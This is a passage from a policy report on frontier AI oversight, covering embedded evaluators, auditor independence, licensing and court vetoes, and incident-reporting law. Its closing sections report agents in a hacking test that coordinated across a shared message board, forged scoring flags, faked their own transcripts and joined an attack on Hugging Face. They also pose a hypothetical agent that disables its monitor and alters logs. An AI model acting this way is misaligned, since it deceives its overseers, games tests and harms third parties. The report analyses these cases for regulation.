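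### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators stay at a developer, rather than leaving after some weeks or months as ordinary auditors do, so they can see decisions while there is still time to change them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, recommends placing independent examiners inside AI developers, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. It notes that the Pentagon already stations its own staff inside weapons factories to watch the work.

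California's AB 1 would do something similar, with evaluators that the state assigns. Mowshowitz notes that California's Department of Justice co-sponsors the bill and that the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author.

Two companies have let in outside evaluators without waiting for a law to require it. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It compared the METR staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

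OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both companies have given up real control, especially Anthropic, which agreed not to veto METR's reports. But comparing METR's staff to bank examiners is too generous, because examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change its practices. METR's staff can only report what they find, and they are inside the company because it invited them.

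| Law or arrangement | What it provides | Who picks the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A compliance audit every year from 2028 | The developer |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards and a register for auditors | The client |
| California AB 1 (bill) | Embedded evaluators at large developers | The state |
| Anthropic's arrangement | Six METR staff with employee-like access | Anthropic |
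| OpenAI's arrangement | Four organisations with agreed scopes | OpenAI |

### Who chooses, pays, dismisses and silences the auditor

A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. If three firms bid for the work and one has a reputation for asking few questions, the company can pick that firm and give price as the reason. Brundage and colleagues write that this has caused recurring problems in other industries.

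Being paid by a developer can compromise an auditor's independence even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the auditor may want to be hired again. Accountants in other fields commonly treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Frontier AI has too few companies for that rule to work easily. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the limit may need to be higher. A firm that audited only five leading developers, for equal fees, would get 20% of its income from each. It would need at least seven such clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. The firm could take on other work, but selling advice to the developers would give it even more to lose by upsetting them.

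The power to dismiss an auditor is harder to deal with because it doesn't depend on money. Research groups like METR study frontier models, and access to unreleased models is extremely valuable for their work. A group that takes no fee may still worry that it will lose access next year if it writes a harsh report. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can end the relationship without explaining why to a regulator.

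Redactions and delays are the hardest to judge, since some are clearly justified. Nobody should publish a working method for stealing a model's weights before the company has fixed the flaw. But suppose an evaluator reports a serious problem on 1 October, the company asks for a 30-day delay, and it releases the model on 15 October. Customers will use the model for 16 days before they can read about the problem. A reasonable rule would let the company withhold the details of a serious finding but never its existence, and would give the regulator the unredacted report immediately.

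#### The evidence from financial auditing

For generations, large companies have hired outsiders to check their accounts, which shows that outsiders can examine a company's most sensitive records without ruining its business. Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI audits, emphasises that auditors stake their reputation on each opinion. For example, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after fraud came to light at Enron, an energy company whose accounts it had approved.

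Andersen had a great deal to lose but approved Enron's accounts anyway, and its punishment came only after investors had lost their money. Punishing an auditor afterward does little to make up for a bankruptcy, and it would do even less to make up for an epidemic. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. Congress tightened the rules after Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but conflicts of interest have persisted.

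Financial auditors also face an "expectations gap". The public tends to believe that a clean audit guarantees there is no fraud, while the auditor has promised much less. AI companies could easily widen this gap. A developer that passes an AAL-1 audit can truthfully advertise that independent experts have audited its model, and few customers will ask about the audit's level.

#### State assignment, pooled fees and oversight of auditors

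AB 1 addresses the problem of choice by having the state assign the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues prefer that private bodies do most audits, both because few governments can hire and keep enough specialists and to prevent one institution from holding all the power over AI. State assignment is compatible with that, because the state can pick a private auditor. But officials would need to know enough to pick well. They would also have to stop evaluators from becoming too friendly with the staff they work beside every day, perhaps by moving them to another company every two years.

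Assigning the auditor doesn't make it independent if the developer still negotiates the fee or can demand a replacement. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 doesn't specify who would pay the evaluators or who could remove them, though both will largely determine how independent the evaluators are.

With *pooled fees*, every covered developer would pay into a fund, and a public body would use it to pay the auditors. A levy of 0.1% on frontier research spending would raise $1 million from a company that spends $1 billion, which Brundage and colleagues estimate is enough for an AAL-2 audit. The company couldn't reward a lenient auditor or punish a strict one. National banks in the United States fund their supervision similarly, through fees to the federal agency that employs their examiners. Brundage and colleagues would require outside payment at AAL-3 and wanted progress towards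 it across the field by the end of 2026.

Somebody also has to check the auditors. After the Enron scandal, the United States set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects firms that audit listed companies and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also suggest that the lead auditor sign the report personally, because a signature requirement has improved results in financial auditing. California's register could grow into such a body, but keeping a list of auditors is much less work than repeating some of their audits to check their quality.

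None of this helps if the public body defers too much to the developer. Brundage and colleagues attribute the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly to a system that let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work, while commercial pressure overrode safety. This happened even though aviation has had a specialised regulator for decades, and California's AI regulators are only getting started.

Having the state assign auditors and pay them from pooled fees looks like the best combination, and the state should adopt it before the audit market grows. Once a few large audit firms depend on fees paid directly by developers, both the firms and the developers will have a reason to defend direct payment.

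### The supply of auditors

Nobody has published a good count of the people qualified to audit a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, and few looked at how companies make decisions.

Giving each of five leading developers six embedded evaluators, the number Anthropic has, would take only 30 people. The difficulty is finding 30 who are both skilled and independent. A team needs to understand model testing, computer security, biology and company governance, and many of the best candidates work for the developers or used to. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts own shares in frontier companies. Those companies are often private, so a former employee may not be able to sell the shares quickly.

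Barring everyone with financial or employment ties to the developer would leave very few auditors, but having no rule would make the word "independent" meaningless. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the company and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. If a long waiting period for former employees would exclude too many experts, recent employees could work on a narrow technical question under a lead auditor with no such ties. Accounting and law firms could also supply people to check records and conduct interviews, leaving the scarce AI specialists free for technical work.

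The shortage already shows in the voluntary arrangements, since both involve METR. An organisation that works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI can compare their practices, which neither company can do alone. But each company will worry about its secrets reaching the other, so METR may need separate teams, which takes more people. If METR has a blind spot, it may miss the same problem at both companies.

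Demand for auditors is about to rise, because the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and Illinois's audits begin a year later. California's register will exclude some poor auditors, but it could also delay good ones if registration is slow. Lawmakers who want audits soon will probably have to pay to train auditors. They should also watch for new firms that do quick, superficial work, since a company can hire one by the deadline and still keep its promise under the accord.

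## Deciding whether training or release may go ahead

A test or an audit can show that a model is dangerous, but neither stops the developer from using it. No company in the United States needs the government's permission to train or release a model. Even under state laws such as SB 53, each developer decides for itself. Several proposals from 2026 would give the government a part in that decision. They range from a right to comment to an outright ban.

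### Who must prove what

The strength of a permission rule depends heavily on the *burden of proof*, meaning whether the developer must show that a model is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous. It also depends on what happens if the overseer misses its deadline for deciding. This table lists the forms roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who must prove what | If the overseer misses its deadline |
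|---|---|---|
| Notice and wait | The developer only gives notice; the government must find grounds to object | The developer goes ahead |
| Review without a veto | The overseer reports what it finds; nobody has to prove anything before release | The developer goes ahead |
| Veto that needs a court | The government must convince a judge that the model is dangerous | The developer goes ahead |
| Licence to release | The developer must show that the finished model is safe enough | The model waits, unless the law grants the licence automatically |
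| Licence to train | The developer must show that its plans and security are good enough | Training waits, with the same exception |
| Cap | The developer must account for its computing; the government doesn't have to show that any model is dangerous | The cap still applies |
| Ban | The government must prove that a system fits the banned description; the developer can't get permission by showing that it is safe | The ban still applies |

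American merger law is an example of notice and wait. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials who want to stop the deal have to go to court.

The order is only approximate, since a cap has no effect if no company comes near it. A deadline can also turn one form into another. If the law grants a licence automatically after 60 days, an agency with too few staff to review applications in time is in effect operating a notice-and-wait rule.

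### OpenAI's blueprint: a review without a veto

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI, which Khan (2026) goes through clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the blueprint, once the federal testing body, CAISI, had enough expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI ran out of time, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

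Suppose the law gave CAISI 30 days to test a model, and on day 25 CAISI found that the model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The company could publish the finding, explain that it considers its filters adequate, and release the model. If CAISI were still testing on day 31, the company could release the model with no finding to publish. A company that expected a bad result would benefit from answering CAISI's questions slowly. The law should at least pause the 30-day limit while CAISI is waiting for the company to respond.

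Khan objects that the rule is weakest when CAISI is most overloaded, and suggests replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. The blueprint relies on publicity and legal liability to keep developers careful, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Khan does accept one reason for the design, which is to avoid giving a single government office control over what companies may release. The design also suits an agency that is still learning how to test, because a mistaken report does less damage than a mistaken refusal.

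OpenAI used to want something stronger. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the company openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023.

### Anthropic's draft bill: a veto that needs a court

Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's. As Khan describes it, the government would test models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tests aircraft, and could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had since circulated in Congress. The bill would make blocking a model much harder.

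Under the draft, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model, initially for 45 days, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. The text is unfinished, and some of its time limits are still in brackets. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out what Commerce would have to prove:

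- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The hardest part could be showing that the danger is "imminent." If an evaluator finds that a model gives excellent help with a biological weapon, the danger is easy to foresee. But Commerce may not know of anyone planning an attack, and by the time it does, the attacker may already have the instructions.

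Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that under the draft bill the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who notes that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of not issuing one. The draft would also bar every other agency from suspending a model, and would bar state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk. Hashim argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

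Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a statement that appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces or chemicals, and agreed that the bar for using that power can't be so high that nobody ever does.

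Mowshowitz replies that workplace accidents are an ordinary danger, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. Even in workplace safety, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the company. Mowshowitz wants the government to block the model first and let the company challenge the decision quickly.

The fear of abuse has some basis. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (June 2026) reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and a restricted version of Mythos. Mowshowitz cites Fable as evidence that the government can already block a model, but says it improvised and damaged relations with allies. A formal procedure with written reasons and a prompt hearing would be better for both Anthropic and the public.

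The burden of proof could also shift during the procedure. Commerce could get a short suspension by presenting serious evidence of danger, and the developer would then have to show that the model was safe enough for the suspension to end. That makes sense because the developer has most of the evidence. Senators were discussing a step in this direction in September 2026. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be given the power to request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models, though their draft would also override state AI laws.

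### A licence to train and a licence to release

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes *approval regulation*, under which a company can't legally sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator approves it on the basis of experiments. The scheme follows the FAA's procedure for certifying a new type of aircraft and applies to any model whose planned training compute exceeds a large threshold. It works in five stages:

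1. *Planning.* The company decides what it wants to build and, if the planned model is above the threshold, applies to the regulator.
2. *Permission to train.* The regulator grants a Training Authorization, which covers the model's details, the timetable and the company's forecast of how the model's abilities will grow. The regulator also confirms that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.
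3. *Training.* While the regulator monitors the run, the two sides write a Certification Basis. The regulator lists each requirement for legal deployment, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets it.
4. *Proof.* After training, the company carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
5. *Permission to deploy.* If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card stating how the company may use it, with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

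The forecast in the second stage lets the regulator compare the model's progress with what the company expected. Suppose the company predicted that the model would complete 5% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training, and it completes 30%. The company evidently doesn't understand how quickly the model is improving, so the regulator could pause the run or add requirements. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating a model's abilities at such checkpoints under any form of regulation, to find out how predictable training is.

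*Certified Safe* acknowledges five main difficulties with the scheme. Companies could use a model without permission, for example internally. Regulators would have to write a complete list of safety requirements and find reliable experiments for each one. A compute threshold might not separate dangerous models from safe ones well, and the process could slow useful innovation. The compute problem has worsened since 2024, now that companies are training some leading models with less than 10^26 operations.

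Negotiating the requirements during training also puts the regulator under pressure to accept easier experiments, because by then the company has spent a great deal on the run and wants to launch. The regulator could reduce this pressure by fixing the basic requirements before training starts and adding others only if the model develops unexpected abilities.

*Certified Safe* supports its choice of the FAA by citing two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year. That figure is out of date, because 67 people died when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025. It also leaves out the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad in aircraft the FAA had certified. Flying is still extremely safe, but aircraft regulators have had decades of crashes to learn from. An AI regulator would have to write its requirements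 with much less experience of how models fail.

### The comparison with drugs

The United States began requiring approval for new drugs after a medicine sold in 1937 killed more than 100 people. The company S.E. Massengill had checked the flavour, appearance and smell of the medicine, a liquid for strep throat, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical found in antifreeze. A 1938 law then made companies submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug.

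Until 1962, US law gave the FDA 60 days to refuse a new drug, which could otherwise go on sale. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in other countries. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days, ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Under OpenAI's blueprint, AI models would be approved automatically if they were not refused by a deadline, as drugs were before 1962.

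Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, examined the comparison with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that a simple copy of drug regulation would fit frontier AI poorly, for four reasons:

- The product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed compound, while a developer may retune a model every week and connect it to new tools.
- Nobody knows the odds of the worst harms. A drug trial can count side effects among patients, but there is no comparable way to count catastrophes that have never happened.
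- The risks can spread. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, whereas one person's use of a model could harm thousands of others.
- Several companies may share responsibility, for instance if one trains a model, another tunes it and a third builds a product with it.

These are good reasons not to copy the FDA's procedures, but they don't show that developers should be free to release whatever they like. A licence could state which tools a model may use and require a new review when that changes. The uncertainty about catastrophes is harder to deal with, because careful drafting can't give a regulator the missing data. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of the problems. *Certified Safe* similarly recommends that agencies start improving tests and writing requirements well before they need them.

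### SB 27: a cap and a waiting period

California's SB 27 would restrict AI developers without requiring anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes its rules as "speed limits". Lifland and colleagues explain the two main ones, which would apply to the very largest developers from 1 April 2027. The first would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to frontier research and development. The second would create a waiting period after a company last changes a model's weights, during which it could not use the model to automate frontier AI research. It could still train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. The bill leaves the percentage and the number of days blank.

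A percentage cap on the chips used for research slows a company compared with what it would otherwise have done, but its research can keep growing as long as it also buys chips to serve customers. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses 700,000 of them for research. Under a 50% cap, it has to cut its research to 500,000 chips, a reduction of 29%. If it has two million chips a year later, the same cap allows a million for research, which is more than it used before the law.

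From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could impose other limits on the pace of development and require that a minimum share of computing go to safety. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, it would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. The state would therefore have to justify any extra limit, but not the basic cap and waiting period, which would apply even if the office did nothing.

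Lifland and colleagues worry most about an exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Because training is becoming more efficient, a company might build a small new model that is better than the large model it has to wait to use, and use the small one for research immediately. Startups could also do research with a large developer's newest model, and the results might reach that developer. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. They also fear that the limits will come too late, since they all expect an AI to outperform human AI researchers in 2027, most likely in the middle of the year or later.

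### Bans and moratoriums

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Under a ban like this, a developer would not be allowed to build the system even with perfect evidence that it was safe.

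The main difficulty is defining superintelligence. Nobody has a superintelligence to examine, so a company might not know it had broken the law until after training the model, when the damage could already be done. The bill tries to prevent this by also banning systems with certain "precursor" traits and pausing advanced AI development, the magazine Reason reported in November 2026. But banning precursors is more likely to outlaw useful systems, and Reason said in its headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

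KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a package introduced on 7 December includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, and Mowshowitz describes one of the new bills, SB 11, as an outright moratorium. How a temporary ban ends matters as much as how long it lasts. Developers can wait out a ban that expires on a fixed date, but a ban that lasts until they can show that the research is safe becomes a licensing requirement for training, with a very demanding test.

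### The two kinds of error

Any overseer who can stop a model will sometimes stop a safe one or allow an unsafe one. Suppose an agency reviews 20 models a year, of which 2 are unsafe, and its review catches 80% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

| | Stopped | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 unsafe models | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 18 safe models | 1.8 | 16.2 |

More than half of the refusals are mistakes, which would give developers reason to complain. But the review cuts the number of unsafe releases from two a year to two every five years. An approved model has about a 2.4% chance of being unsafe, compared with 10% before the review.

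Whether this is a good result depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose stopping a safe model costs $500 million in lost benefits. The next table compares the average yearly costs of this review, no review, and a stricter review that catches 95% of unsafe models but wrongly flags 30% of safe ones. These figures exclude the cost of running the agency.

| Average cost of one unsafe release | No review | Ordinary review | Strict review |
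|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $0.4 billion | $0.98 billion | $2.72 billion |
| $2 billion | $4 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.9 billion |
| $20 billion | $40 billion | $8.9 billion | $4.7 billion |

The best choice differs in each row. The ordinary review is worthwhile once an unsafe release costs about 1.1 times as much as stopping a safe model, or roughly $560 million here. The strict review becomes the better choice at 12 times, or $6 billion. A model with a 2% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster has an average cost of $20 billion, so people who take such disasters seriously will tend to want strict reviews. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand gets an average cost of $100 million and may want no review at all, even if they agree with the others about how good the tests are.

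A quick appeals process would improve these results. A company whose safe model is refused will appeal, and if the appeal takes two weeks, the mistake may cost far less than $500 million. Nobody has the same reason to appeal when the agency approves an unsafe model, so regulators should put more effort into avoiding wrong approvals at the start.

Missed deadlines can undo much of the benefit. Suppose the agency has enough staff to finish only 12 of the 20 reviews in time:

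| If a review is late | Unsafe models released | Safe models held up |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may go ahead | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| The model waits | 0.24 | 8.28 |

Automatic release more than doubles the number of unsafe models that reach the public, compared with the agency finishing every review. Making every model wait delays almost half of the safe ones. Khan's proposed limited extension is better than either, provided the agency spends the extra time on the models that look most dangerous and lets the others be released. A model that has reached a dangerous capability level should never be released automatically.

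### The case for licensing

The strongest reason to require permission in advance is that some harm is irreversible. FDA staff collected the 234 gallons that remained of the poisonous medicine in 1937, but nobody can collect every copy of a model whose weights are public. The argument is weaker for the models that many leading companies keep on their own servers, because the companies can switch them off if they prove dangerous. Even then, a model can do lasting damage before anyone notices. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for instance if a patient dies waiting for a drug that a new model would have helped discover.

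A licence to train also addresses theft before release, because the regulator can inspect a company's security before there are any weights to steal. A simple rule ordering companies to protect their weights would be much easier to pass than a licensing requirement, but officials might not discover that a company's security was poor until after a thief had copied the weights.

Licensing would also make it easier for the government to get information. UK AISI couldn't make Anthropic submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release, because the tests are voluntary. A developer that needed a licence would have to submit its model for testing or not release it. Opponents may fairly say that a law could require testing without requiring a licence, as OpenAI's blueprint does. That would give the government access, but it still couldn't act on what it found.

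### The case against licensing

Large companies could use a licensing system to keep out competitors. Khan describes OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" for startups trying to reach the frontier. If an application costs $2 million, it would take up 0.2% of a $1 billion annual research budget, but 4% of a $50 million one. Large companies could also influence the tests, because CAISI would develop its methods with them and hire their former employees.

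Mowshowitz answers a similar charge against AB 1 and SB 27 by pointing out that their meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier labs, which would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is a good answer about the cost to small companies, but it doesn't address influence over the tests. To limit that influence, Khan suggests that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts check them and keep the final say over their content. Staff who come from a developer should also stay out of that developer's cases for some years.

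#### GovAI's study of delayed releases

Critics also warn that licensing would delay useful models. GovAI, a research centre in Britain, has the best evidence on how often regulation already does this. It collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and checked whether each one reached the EU and UK later than the US, or not at all. It then used public sources to judge the most likely cause.

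| Finding | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that were late or never arrived | 11% | 7% |
| The same figure for Meta alone, the highest of the four companies | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay in getting the top-ranked model | 71 days for one web app | None |

The 71-day wait was for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. Software developers in the EU could use the model through Anthropic's servers as soon as Americans could. Across both markets, GovAI found 68 delays or missing releases and tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, mainly data protection law. It attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power.

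John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to take delays into account when they design AI rules (quoted in Euronews, 2026). But the study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delays, a point Figueiredo (2026) emphasises in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. The Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period studied, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

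The study shows that regulation can keep models out of a market even when nobody has to approve them. Neither the EU nor the UK required a licence to release these models, so the study can't be used to predict how long a licensing agency would take. It also doesn't estimate what the delays cost or how much harm, if any, they prevented. Both estimates would be needed to replace the invented costs in the error example.

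The two markets have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays, which GovAI attributes to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. Delays also became rarer over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. A licensing agency could therefore avoid some delay by publishing its requirements early and answering questions quickly, without relaxing the requirements.

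#### Weak tests and too few testers

A regulator needs reliable tests to decide whether to license a model. Testers still can't tell whether some new models behave better or just recognise when they are being tested, and Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. An official licence could therefore make the public trust a model more than the evidence justifies. But a developer that decides alone has to rely on the same tests, and has more to gain than a regulator from interpreting the results favourably. When the results are unclear, a regulator could limit the licence, for example to a few hundred customers whose use the company monitors closely.

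The most practical objection is the shortage of staff. Khan estimates that one House draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects the biggest problem to be hiring experts, because the companies can pay them more. But there are only about five frontier labs, so Khan thinks government staff could assess them directly rather than rely on a new industry of private assessors.

The number of reviews matters more than the number of companies. If all of the $100 million went to 20 reviews a year, the agency could spend $5 million on each. If five companies each submitted a new version every two weeks, the agency would have to do 130 reviews a year, with about $770,000 for each. OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation, and these would matter even more under a licensing law. As with tests before internal use, a substantial increase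 in the model's abilities or access would be a sensible trigger.

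## Reporting incidents and protecting those who speak up

Releasing a model may turn out to be a mistake, whether or not an agency approved it. Officials will find out sooner if developers have to report serious incidents and employees can safely report those their company doesn't.

### How an incident report works

Suppose a research agent at a large developer switches off the software that monitors it and alters the logs to hide this. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the full text of SB 53, the incident would go through six steps:

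1. *Event.* The agent alters the logs on 1 March, and nobody notices.
2. *Classification.* An engineer finds the altered logs on 9 March. The company then decides whether this is a "critical safety incident". Nobody outside the company takes part in the decision.
3. *Clock.* The company has 15 days from discovering the incident, so its report is due by 24 March. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours.
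4. *Recipient.* The report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. An urgent report goes to the police or another suitable authority.
5. *Inquiry.* The office must review the report. But according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, it has no clear power to make the company change its behaviour.
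6. *Lesson.* Every year from 1 January 2027, the office sends the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

The company has a lot of control over the second and third steps. If it argues that it "discovered" the incident only when its lawyers finished classifying it on 30 March, the deadline moves to 14 April. Counting from discovery also gives a company no reason to search its logs. Anthropic found one of its January incidents only in August, and under a rule like this it would still have had 15 days from then to report it. The law could instead count from when any employee has good reason to suspect an incident, and require regular searches.

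If a company reports a dangerous fault on 10 January 2027, the annual summary may not mention it until January 2028. By then other developers could have made the same mistake several times. The office can pass a report to state agencies or the federal government sooner, but SB 53 doesn't provide for warning other developers. Because the law covers so few companies, a summary that protects their identities may also have to leave out the details that would help anyone else.

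### Definitions and deadlines

This table compares SB 53 with the July 2025 text of the EU Code of Practice and with AB 1. The AB 1 column follows *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), a summary from the office of the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | AB 1 (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Death or injury from loss of control or from access to the weights; harm from a catastrophe; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | Adds loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 |
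| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 24 hours |
| Lives at imminent risk | 24 hours | No separate deadline | 1 hour |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if urgent | The European Commission's AI Office | The government, or an authority if urgent |
| Follow-up | Optional | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | Not in the summary |

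SB 53 counts access to a model's weights as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service stole the best model in the world, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California until the theft led to a death or injury. The Code treats the theft itself as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days.

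SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a second, slightly broader definition of a critical safety incident, which includes the theft of model weights that leads to property damage. If thieves used a stolen model to empty bank accounts, that would be a critical safety incident under this chapter, but not under the chapter on what companies must report unless the losses passed $1 billion. The broader definition helps determine which employees the law protects, and lawmakers could use it for reporting too.

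### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest outside account of the July attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work for METR, and the third, from the research group Redwood Research, was under contract to METR.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use known flaws to break into software. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw didn't provide a way in. Agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat.

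OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Some noticed traces of other agents in the store and found they could leave messages by creating folders there. On the evening of 8 July, one agent set up what became the main message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They hesitated to submit these flags because they believed the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

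The agents also researched ways to fake or delete their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some successful faking, all of it small-scale.

#### Did OpenAI have to report it?

According to the summary of AB 1, it is unclear whether the attack met SB 53's threshold. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the part of the definition about a model deceiving its developer might cover it.

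For that part to apply, the agents must have used deception to subvert OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". Faking transcripts seems to qualify, though OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not deceive its security staff. The law also exempts deception during a test designed to bring it out. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking skill, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. Finally, the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which lawyers would argue about most. Hundreds of agents organising an attack without human direction looks like good evidence of such a risk, but the successful faking was minor and the agents' goal was only to pass a test.

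A careful company would report an attack like this. But the company itself classifies the event, and one that preferred not to report it would have a respectable legal argument.

The deadlines would also have mattered. If OpenAI had discovered the attack on 13 July, AB 1 would have required a report by 14 July and SB 53, if it applied, by 28 July. The Code's five-day limit would have required one by 18 July, though it's less clear how the Code treats an internal model that isn't on the European market.

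#### What an early report can contain

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and mid-August. Until the last visit, they thought "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the message board, referred to a stage of a project, when it was usually an agent's name. They also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

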